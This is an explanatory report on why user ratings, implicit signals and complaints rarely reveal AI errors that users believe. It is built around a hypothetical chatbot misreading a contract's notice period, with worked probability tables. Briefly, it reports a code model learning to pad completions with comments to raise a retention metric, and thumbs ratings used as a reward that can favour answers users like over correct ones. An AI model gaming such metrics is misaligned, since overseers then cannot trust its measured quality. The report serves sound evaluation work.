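# User feedback and product telemetry as evidence of AI errors that users do not notice

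## From an AI error to something the developer can see

Companies that train large language models keep measuring them after release, because pre-release tests run under controlled conditions on questions the testers chose, while customers bring documents, habits and purposes that nobody anticipated. They count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, track how often users ask for a second answer or keep the first, check whether users return the next week, and read support complaints. Most of these signals depend on what the user can see. Visible errors lower ratings and lead to complaints, but a user who gets a wrong answer that looks right may rate it highly, copy it into an email and return the next day, which improves the company's figures.

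*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a survey for the US standards agency NIST, drew on three workshops and 87 papers and found that best practices, validated methods and even common terminology for monitoring are at an early stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the available information into three kinds: data on where and how much a model runs, on how people use the applications that contain it, and on impacts and incidents. Product teams mostly work with the usage data. According to *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), they generally monitor completion rates, response times and satisfaction scores, and also have to do a good deal of manual review of individual cases.

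### A contract, a chatbot and four parties

In a hypothetical case, the manager of a small dental practice uses bookkeeping software that includes a chatbot. On 1 March she uploads the practice's cleaning contract and asks for a summary. The contract renews for another year on 1 July unless the practice gives ninety days' written notice, which means by 2 April. The summary gives the notice period as thirty days. It is short, clear and otherwise accurate, and she clicks the thumbs-up. On 1 June, the last day for giving thirty days' notice, she writes to cancel. The cleaning company replies that she is two months late, and the practice owes another year of fees.

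The developer here is the company that trained the language model and can change it. The deployer is the bookkeeping firm, which built a product on that model. The user is the manager. The person harmed is the owner of the practice, who pays the bill and has never opened the chatbot. Sometimes one company is both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, and often the user is also the person harmed. It is still safer to start by treating the four roles as separate.

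The EU's 2024 AI Act divides the roles differently. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority for more than personal purposes. That would make the dental practice the deployer and the bookkeeping firm a "downstream provider", since the firm integrates a model into its own system. Under the Act, providers carry out "post-market monitoring", which means collecting and reviewing experience from use.

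The bookkeeping firm keeps telemetry, meaning automatic records of how people use the product, including the upload, how long the answer took and the return visits. The manager's thumbs-up is explicit feedback, a judgement she chose to give. If she had asked for a fresh summary or pasted this one into her calendar, an analyst might have inferred a judgement from her behaviour, which would be implicit feedback. Neither kind of feedback is ground truth, an independent fact or outcome that settles whether the output was right. Here the ground truth is a clause in the contract, which anyone who opened the document on 1 March could have read. The cleaning company's reply also revealed it three months later, by which time the mistake had been costly. Many errors are much harder to settle. Rao and colleagues cite research that describes ground-truth labels for deployed systems as "often delayed,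 costly, or entirely unavailable".

### The six steps

Before the developer can act on the mistake, six things have to happen:

1. The output is wrong.
2. Someone notices.
3. Someone reports it.
4. The report reaches the developer.
5. Someone matches the report to a particular output and a particular version of the model.
6. The developer uses it.

An error can be lost anywhere after the first line. The chances of passing each step multiply, so even with a decent pass rate at every step, very few errors can end up reaching the developer. The practical question for anyone judging a deployed model, or a company's claims about one, is which of these steps usually fail and what a developer can do about each.

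### A wrong answer that the user misses

In the telemetry from 1 March, the faulty summary looks the same as a good one. The request completed, the answer came back quickly, and the user seemed content.

Developers run automatic checks on live traffic. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layers: filters and classifiers that screen inputs and outputs in real time, slower classifiers that go over the flagged conversations, and periodic reviews of aggregated logs. The live filters look for harmful content and policy breaches, so they would not flag "thirty days". Even in settings that suit them better, automatic monitors miss a fair amount. The paper cites a study of production incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

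That leaves the manager, who asked for a summary because she did not want to read the contract, so she is badly placed to catch a mistake in the summary. She gave an honest thumbs-up based on what she could see, a clear and quick answer. The detection rate, the share of errors that users notice, is likely to be low for tasks like this one, where checking the answer means doing the work the user hoped to avoid.

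The error is unnoticed until 1 June. After that, the manager knows that something went wrong, though she may blame the cleaning company or her own memory before she thinks of the summary. If she traces the error to the summary but tells nobody, it is noticed but unreported, and has produced no complaint or other sign of trouble that the deployer or the developer could detect.

A user who believes a wrong answer and a user who notices the error but leaves without mentioning it look the same to the developer, and published counts often combine them. Potts and Sudhof had an AI model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations, and they call a failure "invisible" when the user gave no overt indication of a problem, which includes both kinds of user. Only 12% of the failures they found were plainly visible.

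An easier complaint form may raise the reporting rate, the share of noticed errors that users report or otherwise signal, but it doesn't help with errors that users take for correct answers. To catch those, someone other than the user has to check the output, or the developer has to learn the outcome later.

### Reporting after the moment has passed

Suppose the manager goes back to the summary in June, sees what happened, and wants to withdraw her thumbs-up. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) found that ChatGPT users could not change a rating after submitting it, even if they had since learned something new. Asking the same question again was a poor substitute, because the model would probably word its answer differently. Their survey of 526 users dates from May 2023, and a year later they found the basic functions much the same, but current products may well differ.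 In a product that works this way, her thumbs-up from 1 March would remain in the satisfaction figures.

Among the 78 survey respondents who had not used any of ChatGPT's feedback features, the most common reason was not knowing about them (34.6%). The group was small and the survey exploratory, so the exact figure may not be reliable. In workshops run by Rao and colleagues, one participant expected people to ignore automated pop-up surveys, or only unhappy people to answer them. A pop-up might have reached the manager in March, when she was happy, but she would not see one in June. Workshop participants were also unsure where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

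The owner of the practice is worse off. As Cooper and Zafiroglu point out, the chatbot's interface accepts feedback only from someone who has prompted it, so the owner is harmed by the mistake but cannot report it there. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes a standing channel where people who interact with a particular system can report harm they believe it caused them, with the reports pooled into an evaluation of that system. An owner who never used the chatbot could report through such a channel only if its operators defined the group it serves broadly enough. This gap matters because Sidhu and colleagues see no way to detect some incidents with diffuse effects except through reports from the people affected. These can be bug reports to the deployer, or police or news reports that an incident database later picks up.

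### From the deployer's inbox to the developer

If the manager complains, she will most likely write to the bookkeeping firm, whose name is on the product. The firm may apologise and offer a refund without telling the developer.

OpenAI's rules for business customers illustrate what lies between the two. These customers use the models through an API, the interface that lets one company's software call another's. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* explains that feedback sharing is off by default and that only an owner of the customer's account can turn it on. Turning it on adds a thumbs-down button to the Playground, a page where the customer's own staff try out models. A thumbs-down that the manager gives inside the bookkeeping software does not pass through that button. Separate settings, also off by default, let the customer share its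 inputs and outputs or its evaluation data. Customers with zero data retention, which means that the developer does not store inputs and outputs after processing, with stated exceptions, cannot opt in to any of this sharing.

There are good reasons for these barriers. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that privacy commitments to business customers may also prevent sharing. As a result, a developer does not know how well its model performs in someone else's product unless the deployer finds out and tells the developer.

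Health care has a similar division of labour. In the scheme of *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), developers track algorithm drift and system stability, while the organisations that adopt a tool look at safety in clinical work. Data silos may limit the information they share. Applied to the contract, this arrangement would leave the developer with a record of stable service, while the complaint stayed with the bookkeeping firm.

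Evidence of an error reaches the developer more directly when the developer runs the chatbot itself. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that when a person rates an answer in ChatGPT, the company may use the entire conversation for training, even if that person has opted out of training in general. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training* says that Anthropic also stores the whole conversation when a user gives a thumbs rating. If the manager had used one of these products, her click on 1 March could have sent the developer both the contract text and the faulty summary. Together these are enough to find the mistake, but her rating would have labelled the conversation a success.

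### Matching a complaint to a cause

If the bookkeeping firm does forward the ticket ("Your contract tool got our notice period wrong"), an engineer needs the conversation from March, the uploaded file, the model version running that day and the instructions the firm's software added. The model may have misread the clause, the software may have cut the clause when shortening the document to fit the model's input limit, or a bad scan may have turned a 90 into a 30. The developer can fix a misreading by its model, but the bookkeeping firm has to fix the other faults, which retraining would not solve.

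*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends linking each user report to the system's environment and its trajectory, the logged sequence of steps it took. It also recommends ranking reports by frequency and business impact, and by those criteria one ticket about a cleaning contract would not rank high. Few developers mention the tracing problem in public. Sidhu and colleagues read the published safety frameworks of eleven companies and found clear reporting channels in six. Only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's frameworks clearly addressed downstream attribution, broadly the ability to trace a model's outputs once other people have them. Internal practice may be better than the published policies.

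Matching user reports to their causes is hard even when users notice and report many problems. In March 2026 Anthropic began investigating reports that Claude Code, its programming tool, had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three separate changes: a lower default setting for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once sat idle for over an hour, and an instruction to keep answers short. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither its own use of the tool nor its tests reproduced the problems. It fixed the last of them on 20 April, and credited users who had sent reports through the tool's feedback command or posted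 specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

These users were programmers who understood the work the tool was failing at, and it still took more than a month. The manager's complaint comes three months late and concerns a single answer. Engineers also may not be allowed to look for that answer. Anthropic explains, in an earlier account of a quality problem quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that its privacy controls limit when engineers can see users' conversations, especially those that nobody has reported as feedback.

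### What the developer does with it

If the ticket arrives with the March conversation attached, the simplest thing the developer can do is fix the error and add a test case that requires later versions to get notice periods right. The Claude Code episode ended with Anthropic restoring the old setting, fixing the bug and removing the instruction.

Developers can also use feedback in aggregate, and the thumbs-up of 1 March can be included without anyone reading the conversation. One such use is the A/B test, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tries a candidate model on a small number of users before launch and looks at aggregate thumbs ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

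Developers also use ratings to train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the model writes two answers to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how a person would rate a new answer. The developer then adjusts the language model to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely. Ratings from the public can be used in the same process. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a further reward signal, so the same kind of click helped train the model and helped OpenAI decide whether to launch it.

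This can reduce errors when people catch them. Cooper and Zafiroglu recount that OpenAI trained reward models on answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as non-factual, along with additional labelled comparisons, and that these models made GPT-4 less prone than GPT-3.5 to invent facts. The manager's click would have the opposite effect, because it would count as one vote for the version that wrote "thirty days" and, if used in training, as a small reward for writing more summaries like it.

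## What each feedback signal records

The practice manager rated her summary, but most people read an answer without rating it, so companies also rely on implicit feedback. For each of seven common signals, the table lists the event it records, a usual formula, the people who tend to produce the signal, and the likely result when an answer is wrong but looks right. Companies define these signals differently, so rates with the same name can measure different things in different products.

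| Signal | Event | Usual formula | Who tends to produce it | A wrong answer that looks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs rating | User clicks up or down | Positivity: thumbs-up ÷ all ratings. Rating rate: rated answers ÷ all answers | Frequent users | Thumbs-up, or no rating |
| Regeneration | User asks for another answer to the same prompt | Regenerated answers ÷ all answers | People who dislike the first answer or want alternatives | No regeneration, so it looks like a success |
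| Dissatisfied follow-up | Next message repeats, corrects or complains | Negative follow-ups ÷ all follow-ups | People who see a fault and stay to fix it | User changes the subject, which counts as neutral |
| Acceptance rate | User inserts a suggestion | Accepted ÷ shown | Anyone using a tool that makes suggestions, mostly programmers | Accepted |
| Persistence | Software finds accepted text still in place after a set time | Unchanged after X seconds ÷ accepted | Anyone who accepts a suggestion | Persists until someone finds the fault |
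| Retention | User comes back in a later period | Returning users ÷ users in the earlier period | Everyone, including people whose employer chose the tool | User comes back |
| Support ticket | User writes to the company | Tickets ÷ active users | People with a problem worth the trouble of writing | No ticket, or a late one |

### Thumbs ratings and regenerated answers

Users rate very few answers. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) analyzed nine weeks of logs from 372 Google programmers who used a chat assistant inside the company's code editor. The programmers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found 65 thumbs-down clicks in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant, or 0.16%, although these users had volunteered their logs for research. Visitors to the website of an older Meta chatbot gave feedback more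 often. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports that they liked 3.4% to 4.0% of turns, depending on the size of the model, and flagged another 1.1% to 1.25% as nonsensical or incorrect. People who visit a website to try a research chatbot are probably keener to judge it than programmers who use an assistant at work.

Surveys give a very different impression from logs of how often users rate responses. Of the ChatGPT users in Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 76% had given a thumbs rating at some point, and just over half of those said they did so at least about half the times they used the product. Logs are a better guide to frequency, because the researchers sought people who had submitted feedback and relied on their memory. The survey is more useful as evidence of who gives ratings. Daily users were more likely to do so than occasional users, though the association was weak.

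*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's study of its own product, which around a tenth of the world's adults had adopted by July 2025. According to a passage quoted in National Review, messages that ask for information or advice scored higher than others, both in direct user feedback and on an automatic measure of satisfaction. The passage doesn't give the share of answers that people rate. The higher scores are also hard to read as a sign of accuracy, because people who ask for information often can't check what they get.

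*Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyses 563,612 rated interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, of which 79.8% had a thumbs-up. The monthly share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. Better answers or a change in who was rating could explain the rise. The researchers drew nearly the same number of interactions from each full month, so the totals don't show how often users rate Claude's answers.

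Together, the Google and Anthropic figures give a rough idea of scale. If users rate 0.6% of a million answers and four in five ratings are positive, the company gets 4,800 thumbs-up and 1,200 thumbs-down, and 994,000 answers go unrated. A few thousand ratings may be enough to compare two versions of a product, but they come only from users who chose to give one.

The Claude data also contain some direct evidence on errors that users believe. An AI classifier identified conversations in which the user had apparently adopted a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory, with Claude's help. These conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Conversations in which users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it had a much lower share. Claude had served both groups badly, but only the second group knew it. This pattern is what one would expect if ratings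 follow the user's belief about the answer, though the classifier makes mistakes and these cases are far more extreme than a wrong answer about a notice period.

A regeneration is harder to interpret than a thumbs-down, because someone who asks for a second birthday message may simply want a choice. In 2023, ChatGPT prompted users to rate a regenerated answer as better, worse or the same, and 63% of Cooper and Zafiroglu's respondents said they had done so at some point. Comparing the two answers can expose an error by accident. If the manager had regenerated her summary and the second version had given ninety days, she might have noticed the conflict and checked the contract. But she had no reason to regenerate it, because the first summary looked fine.

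### Complaints in the next message

People who notice a fault often write another prompt instead of rating the response. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), one participant said "it's easier" to re-prompt, and four others described doing the same. Some stop giving feedback after the chatbot gets basic things wrong more than twice, or give up on the task if it isn't working within 15 to 20 minutes.

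The logs that Hong and colleagues studied show the same preference. They found 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones, together about 230 times the 65 dislikes, as well as 199 complaints and 187 dismissals. A program flagged a message as a repeat or rephrasing if it closely resembled the one before it, and found complaints and dismissals by matching fixed phrases. A language model then checked the matches.

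They called another signal "skim" and counted 756 cases of it. The program flagged an answer when the user's next message arrived within 30 seconds and also within 0.15 seconds per character of the answer. For answers longer than 200 characters, only the 30-second limit matters, because the per-character limit is higher. A manager who found the notice period in the first line of a long answer and asked about the fee twenty seconds later would match the rule, even if the answer satisfied her.

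*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often users' follow-up messages express any judgement of the previous response. It used 10,000 instances from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. Each instance contained the conversation so far, a request, the model's response and the user's next message. A language model classified about 82% of the next messages as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. The researchers then read 200 of the messages and found that about 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the previous answer, while the rest were follow-up questions about it.

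People usually respond to an answer by asking for something else, whether the answer was correct or contained an error they didn't notice. Each instance also required a next message, which many conversations don't have. A third of the conversations in the Google logs ended after a single request.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied when users give feedback during a conversation. They hand-labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 34 from WildChat and the rest from LMSYS, which comes from a site where people compare models. They counted four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out a mistake, pointing it out with a correction, and asking for something the answer had left out. Negative feedback was common, especially later in a conversation, and praise was rare. In LMSYS, 43 of 74 second messages contained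 feedback, compared with 24 of 25 from the fifth message onward. In WildChat, the figures were 30 of 34 and 85 of 86. The LMSYS shares are pushed up because earlier researchers had already marked feedback in those conversations.

Two teams using WildChat reported feedback rates of 18% and over 90%. Most of the gap probably comes from what they counted. Liu and colleagues included requests such as labelling a chart's axis, on the grounds that the first answer fell short, while Peng and colleagues counted only explicit opinions. Liu's WildChat sample was also small and consisted of long conversations, with around six user messages each. A company could accurately report either figure for the same product, depending on what it counts and which conversations it samples.

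Conversations may be long because something needs fixing. Nam and colleagues scored the programmers' messages for sentiment and found that conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns, compared with four for neutral ones. A user who believes a wrong answer has less reason to continue, so the error is more likely to be in a short conversation that looks efficient.

Automatic labeling also misses much of the feedback that human readers find. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages they had marked as feedback, even with their improved instructions. Nam and colleagues used automatic labeling to find sentiment in about 8% of turns (7% negative and 1% positive), but their first attempt misread pasted error messages as anger. After they corrected for that, the automatic label matched a human label in 75% of 150 sampled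 turns.

In OpenAI's data, by contrast, an automatic classifier found good interactions more than four times as common as bad ones by mid-2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). ChatGPT's users may be happier than WildChat's, but the classifiers also measured different things. The quality of an interaction is also hard to judge. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* notes that the OpenAI study's human annotators barely agreed on it, with a kappa of 0.13, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

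Many complaints are not about errors. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model judge whether negative feedback from real conversations would apply to anyone asking the same question. The model judged that 47.9% of it would. The rest included cases like a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan. In the *UXBench* data, the most common failure was verbosity. Peng and colleagues found that users complained when a model had correctly refused a sensitive request, although Liu and colleagues found refusals in under 3% of responses, and no more often before negative feedback than elsewhere. Praise can also mislead, since some of it came from people encouraging a model to keep answering improper requests.

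Complaints about a real fault are still useful. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked models to revise answers from real conversations with and without the user's feedback. The larger model addressed the user's point in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, and a smaller model did so in 53% and 26%. An AI judge scored the revisions but agreed only weakly with human readers on the real conversations, so the exact sizes of these effects are doubtful. In a parallel test with errors that the researchers had planted, the judge agreed well with human readers, and feedback again helped.

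### Acceptance and persistence in code

Programming tools such as GitHub Copilot suggest code as the programmer types and can record whether the programmer inserts each suggestion, a signal that chatbots mostly lack. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) defines the acceptance rate as accepted suggestions divided by suggestions shown, and reports a rate of 27% for Copilot at the time. An earlier tool had a reported rate of 10%. The researchers attributed the gap to differences in the kind of suggestion or in the interface, so the two rates are weak evidence of which tool was right more often.

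Ziegler and colleagues, who worked at GitHub, suspected that acceptance stopped the clock too early. A programmer who accepts bad code wastes time reading it and then more time deleting it. They therefore checked each accepted suggestion after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds and calculated two further rates:

- Persistence rate = suggestions still unchanged after X seconds ÷ suggestions accepted.
- Fuzzy persistence rate = suggestions still mostly unchanged after X seconds ÷ suggestions accepted, where "mostly unchanged" means a Levenshtein distance, a count of single-character edits, of less than 33%.

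They then compared these measures with a survey in which about 2,000 Copilot users rated statements about their own productivity. Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with the ratings, at 0.24. Every persistence measure had a weaker correlation, and those taken after a longer wait tended to have the weakest.

That result was reasonable, since GitHub was asking whether people felt productive. A programmer feels productive at about the moment of accepting a suggestion, and ten minutes later the code is just part of the file. Even so, a correlation of 0.24 accounts for less than 6% of the variation between people. The survey didn't measure whether the code was correct, so the study can't show that acceptance is the better guide to errors.

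GitHub later moved away from acceptance as its main target. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that focusing heavily on acceptance could favour a high volume of short, simple suggestions. Suppose one model shows 100 suggestions of five characters each, and programmers accept 50 and keep them all. Another shows 100 suggestions of 200 characters each, and programmers accept 30 and keep 20. The first model has the higher acceptance rate, 50% to 30%, but it leaves only 250 characters in the file, compared with 4,000 from the second. GitHub added accepted-and-retained characters to its measures to count the code that stays. It reports that a newer model raised this figure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

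Counting characters is also flawed because it favours length. In training, an early version of the newer model learned to write longer completions full of comments, and GitHub had to penalise them. Needless comments do no harm when the program runs, so a programmer may well leave them in.

The definitions have also become more complicated as the products have grown. According to GitHub's reference for its current usage metrics, clicking the Copy button counts as an acceptance, but copying the same code with Ctrl+C does not. A prompt that produces three blocks of code adds three to the count of outputs, while a single click to accept adds one to the count of acceptances. Edits that an AI agent makes directly in a file don't count toward the suggestion metrics and appear instead as lines added or deleted. In a team that relies on agents, the acceptance rate therefore covers a small part of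 the AI-written code.

Persistence catches faults that appear soon after acceptance. If a suggestion calls a function that doesn't exist, the programmer accepts it, runs the program, sees an error and deletes the line. Persistence then records a failure, although acceptance has already recorded a success. Fuzzy persistence can miss even some errors that the programmer catches. Changing one comparison from "less than" to "at most" may fix a serious bug in a forty-line suggestion, but the suggestion still counts as mostly unchanged. Strict persistence records a failure even when the programmer only renames a variable.

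Other bugs pass both measures. Suppose a programmer at the bookkeeping firm asks for a function that calculates the last day for giving ninety days' notice, and the suggested code subtracts three calendar months from the renewal date. The programmer tests it on the dental practice's contract, which renews on 1 July. It returns 1 April, which is a day earlier than necessary but harmless, and the programmer accepts the code. For a contract that renews on 1 May, it returns 1 February, which outside leap years is only 89 days before renewal, so a customer who relies on it gives notice a day late. The code runs, reads well and is still there after ten minutes. It may stay for years unless a later bug report or revert reveals the error.

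Don-Yehiya and colleagues deliberately created such errors. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive users loses its final condition and deletes every user. In another, a reversed check allows only non-administrators to install a program. Both still read naturally. A programmer would probably notice the first error as soon as the command ran, but the users would already be deleted. The second could go unnoticed until someone tried to install the program.

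### Return visits and support tickets

Measured retention depends on the length of the periods and on what counts as activity. Nam and colleagues called programmers retained if they used the assistant in the first four weeks of the study and sent at least one request in the next four. Programmers whose earlier messages had been more negative were slightly less likely to come back, with a correlation of 0.15. The researchers describe retention as a lagging signal that shows dissatisfaction but not its cause. Besides the quality of the answers, it reflects everything else that keeps people using a product, such as habit, price or an employer's licence. The manager would count as retained in April and May, when she still believed the summary. She might also count in July, because the chatbot comes with software that the practice needs for its accounts.

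Support tickets are the most informative of the seven signals because a person describes the problem in words, but they take the most effort. Cooper and Zafiroglu's figures for written feedback inside ChatGPT give some idea of who makes that effort. Only 29% of respondents had ever written feedback, compared with 76% who had used the thumbs, and people who had used other AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to have written it. Of the 152 respondents who had written feedback, 11% had received any follow-up from OpenAI.

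Companies usually turn tickets into a rate by dividing them by the number of active users in the same month. When users discover an error late, this method counts their complaints in the wrong month. If the chatbot misread the manager's contract in March and she writes to the bookkeeping firm in June, March's complaint count stays low and her ticket raises the rate for June, when the firm may already be using a different model.

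## What can be inferred when nobody complains

The bookkeeping firm heard nothing about the manager's summary in March. Whether that silence suggests the summary was right depends on how likely a complaint would have been if it was wrong. The calculation uses the detection rate, d, and the reporting rate, r, which covers only the errors that users notice. It also uses the error rate, e (the share of answers that are wrong), and f, the share of correct answers that draw a complaint.

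A wrong answer leads to a complaint with probability d × r, so it passes in silence with probability 1 − dr. A correct answer passes in silence with probability 1 − f. Silent wrong answers therefore make up e(1 − dr) of all answers, and silent correct ones make up (1 − e)(1 − f). Dividing the silent wrong answers by all the silent answers gives the chance that an answer nobody complained about is wrong:

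P(error | silence) = e(1 − dr) / [e(1 − dr) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

Suppose that 10% of answers are wrong, users notice 30% of the errors and report 5% of those they notice, and 0.5% of correct answers draw a complaint. Out of 10,000 answers, the company would see this:

| | Complaint | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 15 | 985 | 1,000 |
| Correct answers | 45 | 8,955 | 9,000 |
| All answers | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

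Of the 9,940 answers that drew no complaint, 985 are wrong, or 9.9%. The error rate across all 10,000 answers is 10%, so the absence of a complaint lowers the chance of an error by about a tenth of a percentage point. A complaint is more informative, since 15 of the 60 concern real errors, which raises the chance to 25%.

These rates are invented, but a much higher reporting rate would not change the result much. If users reported every error they noticed, silence would lower the chance of an error only from 10% to about 7%, because they never notice 70% of the errors.

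### Fewer complaints, more errors

Companies often watch the trend in complaints rather than the level because they assume the biases stay constant and cancel out. That is true only if d and r stay the same from one version of the product to the next.

Suppose a developer releases an update that makes answers tidier and more fluent but gets more figures wrong. The error rate rises from 10% to 12%. The errors are also harder to see, so users notice 20% of them instead of 40%, and they still report 5% of the errors they notice. Multiplying the three rates gives 2.0 valid complaints per thousand answers before the update and 1.2 after it. Complaints about real errors fall by 40% while errors rise by 20%, and unnoticed errors rise from 60 to 96 per thousand answers.

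Complaints can also rise when errors fall. If the developer starts showing the relevant contract clause next to each summary, the error rate might fall to 8% and the detection rate rise to 60%. Valid complaints would then rise to 2.4 per thousand, and a manager who judged the update by its complaints would want to undo it.

The reporting rate can also change when the rate of underlying problems does not. In medicine, for example, reports to the EU's database of suspected drug reactions grew, and *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* attributes much of that growth to a change in the law that took effect in 2012. Most of the increase seems to have come from patients and other laypeople reporting reactions that were not serious. Someone looking only at the totals might have concluded that medicines were getting more dangerous.

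### When silence is good evidence

If an error would almost certainly have caused a visible reaction, silence is strong evidence that there was no error. Code that fails to run is the clearest case. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's code suggestions crash, that programmers notice 99% of the crashes, and that they paste the error message back into the chat for 90% of the crashes they notice. If a programmer has run a suggestion and not pasted an error message, the chance that the suggestion crashed drops from 10% to 1.2%.

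But code can also be wrong without crashing, like the function that subtracts three calendar months instead of ninety days. Suppose that 6% of suggestions crash and another 4% run but give wrong results, and that programmers notice only a tenth of the wrong results and report 5% of those. Silence then lowers the chance of an error from 10% to 4.9%. Nearly all the crashes draw complaints, so about 86% of the errors left among the silent cases are wrong results. Silence can therefore be good evidence that code runs but poor evidence that it is correct, and a single error rate doesn't show this difference.

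Silence is stronger evidence when many people have read the same answer. If 100 people read an AI-written help article and none complain, the chance that it contains an error falls from 10% to 3.9% at the rates in the table. This assumes that the readers react independently and that each has some chance of noticing the error. Silence is much weaker evidence for a chatbot that writes a new answer for every user, because each answer has only one reader. And if no ordinary reader could spot a particular mistake, silence from more readers doesn't make the article any less likely to contain it.

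### Complaints as a missing-data problem

If a company knew what share of errors its users notice and what share of those they report, it could calculate its error rate from its complaints. Usually it knows neither. Suppose it reads every complaint and finds 1.5 valid ones per thousand answers. That fits the example above, in which 10% of answers are wrong, users notice 30% of the errors, and they report 5% of those they notice. It also fits an error rate of 30% with a detection rate of 10% and the same reporting rate, or an error rate of 3% with a detection rate of 50% and a reporting rate of 10%. Collecting more complaints would make the 1.5 figure more precise but would not show which of these combinations is correct.

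Whether someone rates an answer depends partly on its quality, which is what the company is trying to measure, so the ratings are not a fair sample of what users think. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random". Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) describe the problem for chatbot ratings in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*. Within any one topic, the company can count the answers, the ratings and the positive ratings. It has to estimate three unknown quantities: the share of answers that satisfy people, how often satisfied people leave a rating, and how often dissatisfied people do. The counts give only two equations, so infinitely many combinations of the three quantities fit them.

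They then simulated how far off a simple average could be. They took about 10,000 chatbot answers, 62.5% of which counted as good by GPT-4's scores, and generated ratings from users who were up to ten times as likely to respond when dissatisfied. Only 26% of the ratings were positive. Four statistical models that made weak or wrong assumptions about who responds missed the true figure by 22 to 33 percentage points. A model that started from rough expectations about response rates came closer, estimating 55% with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. The improvement came from the researchers' assumptions about users, so the estimate will be wrong for any product where those assumptions are wrong.

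A bigger problem for finding unnoticed errors is that Morandi and Viswanathan define a good answer as one a person would find satisfactory, and their simulated users always rate accurately by that standard. The manager was satisfied in March, so her summary would count as good. Their correction also tends to raise the estimate. About 80% of the rated Claude conversations in the previous section had a thumbs-up. If dissatisfied users were 2.5 times as likely to leave a rating, the typical ratio Morandi and Viswanathan assume, the corrected satisfaction rate would be about 91%. That might well be a better estimate of satisfaction, but it would be no closer to the share of correct answers.

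Silence is just as ambiguous with implicit feedback. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, use the example of copying an answer. Someone who doesn't copy it may dislike it, or may like it and have no use for a copy. People often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy part of a casual chat, however much they enjoyed it. So a company can't treat every uncopied answer as a failure, much as it can't treat every answer without a complaint as a success. Here too, the aim is to infer whether the user liked the answer, so a wrong answer that the user liked and copied counts as a positive example.

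### Checking only the answers that draw complaints

Doctors can misjudge a screening test if they investigate only the cases that look suspicious. If they give the definitive test only to patients who screened positive, they will rarely discover the patients whom the screening missed. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this verification bias and explains that it overstates sensitivity (the share of sick people the test catches) and understates specificity (the share of healthy people it clears).

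A complaint works like a positive screening result. If the company in the table investigates all 60 complaints and nothing else, it will confirm 15 errors, all of them reported in complaints. Complaints will then seem to reveal 100% of errors, when they reveal only 15 out of 1,000, or 1.5%. A developer can truthfully say that it investigated every complaint and fixed every confirmed fault, and still know very little about its error rate.

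Someone has to check some of the negatives to correct for the bias. According to *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a correction is possible in principle if at least one person with a negative screening result gets the definitive test, but the standard methods work badly when the screening missed only a few cases. This isn't much of an obstacle for common errors, since a random sample of 200 silent answers from the table would contain about 20 wrong ones. But an error that occurs once in 50,000 answers would probably not appear in the sample.

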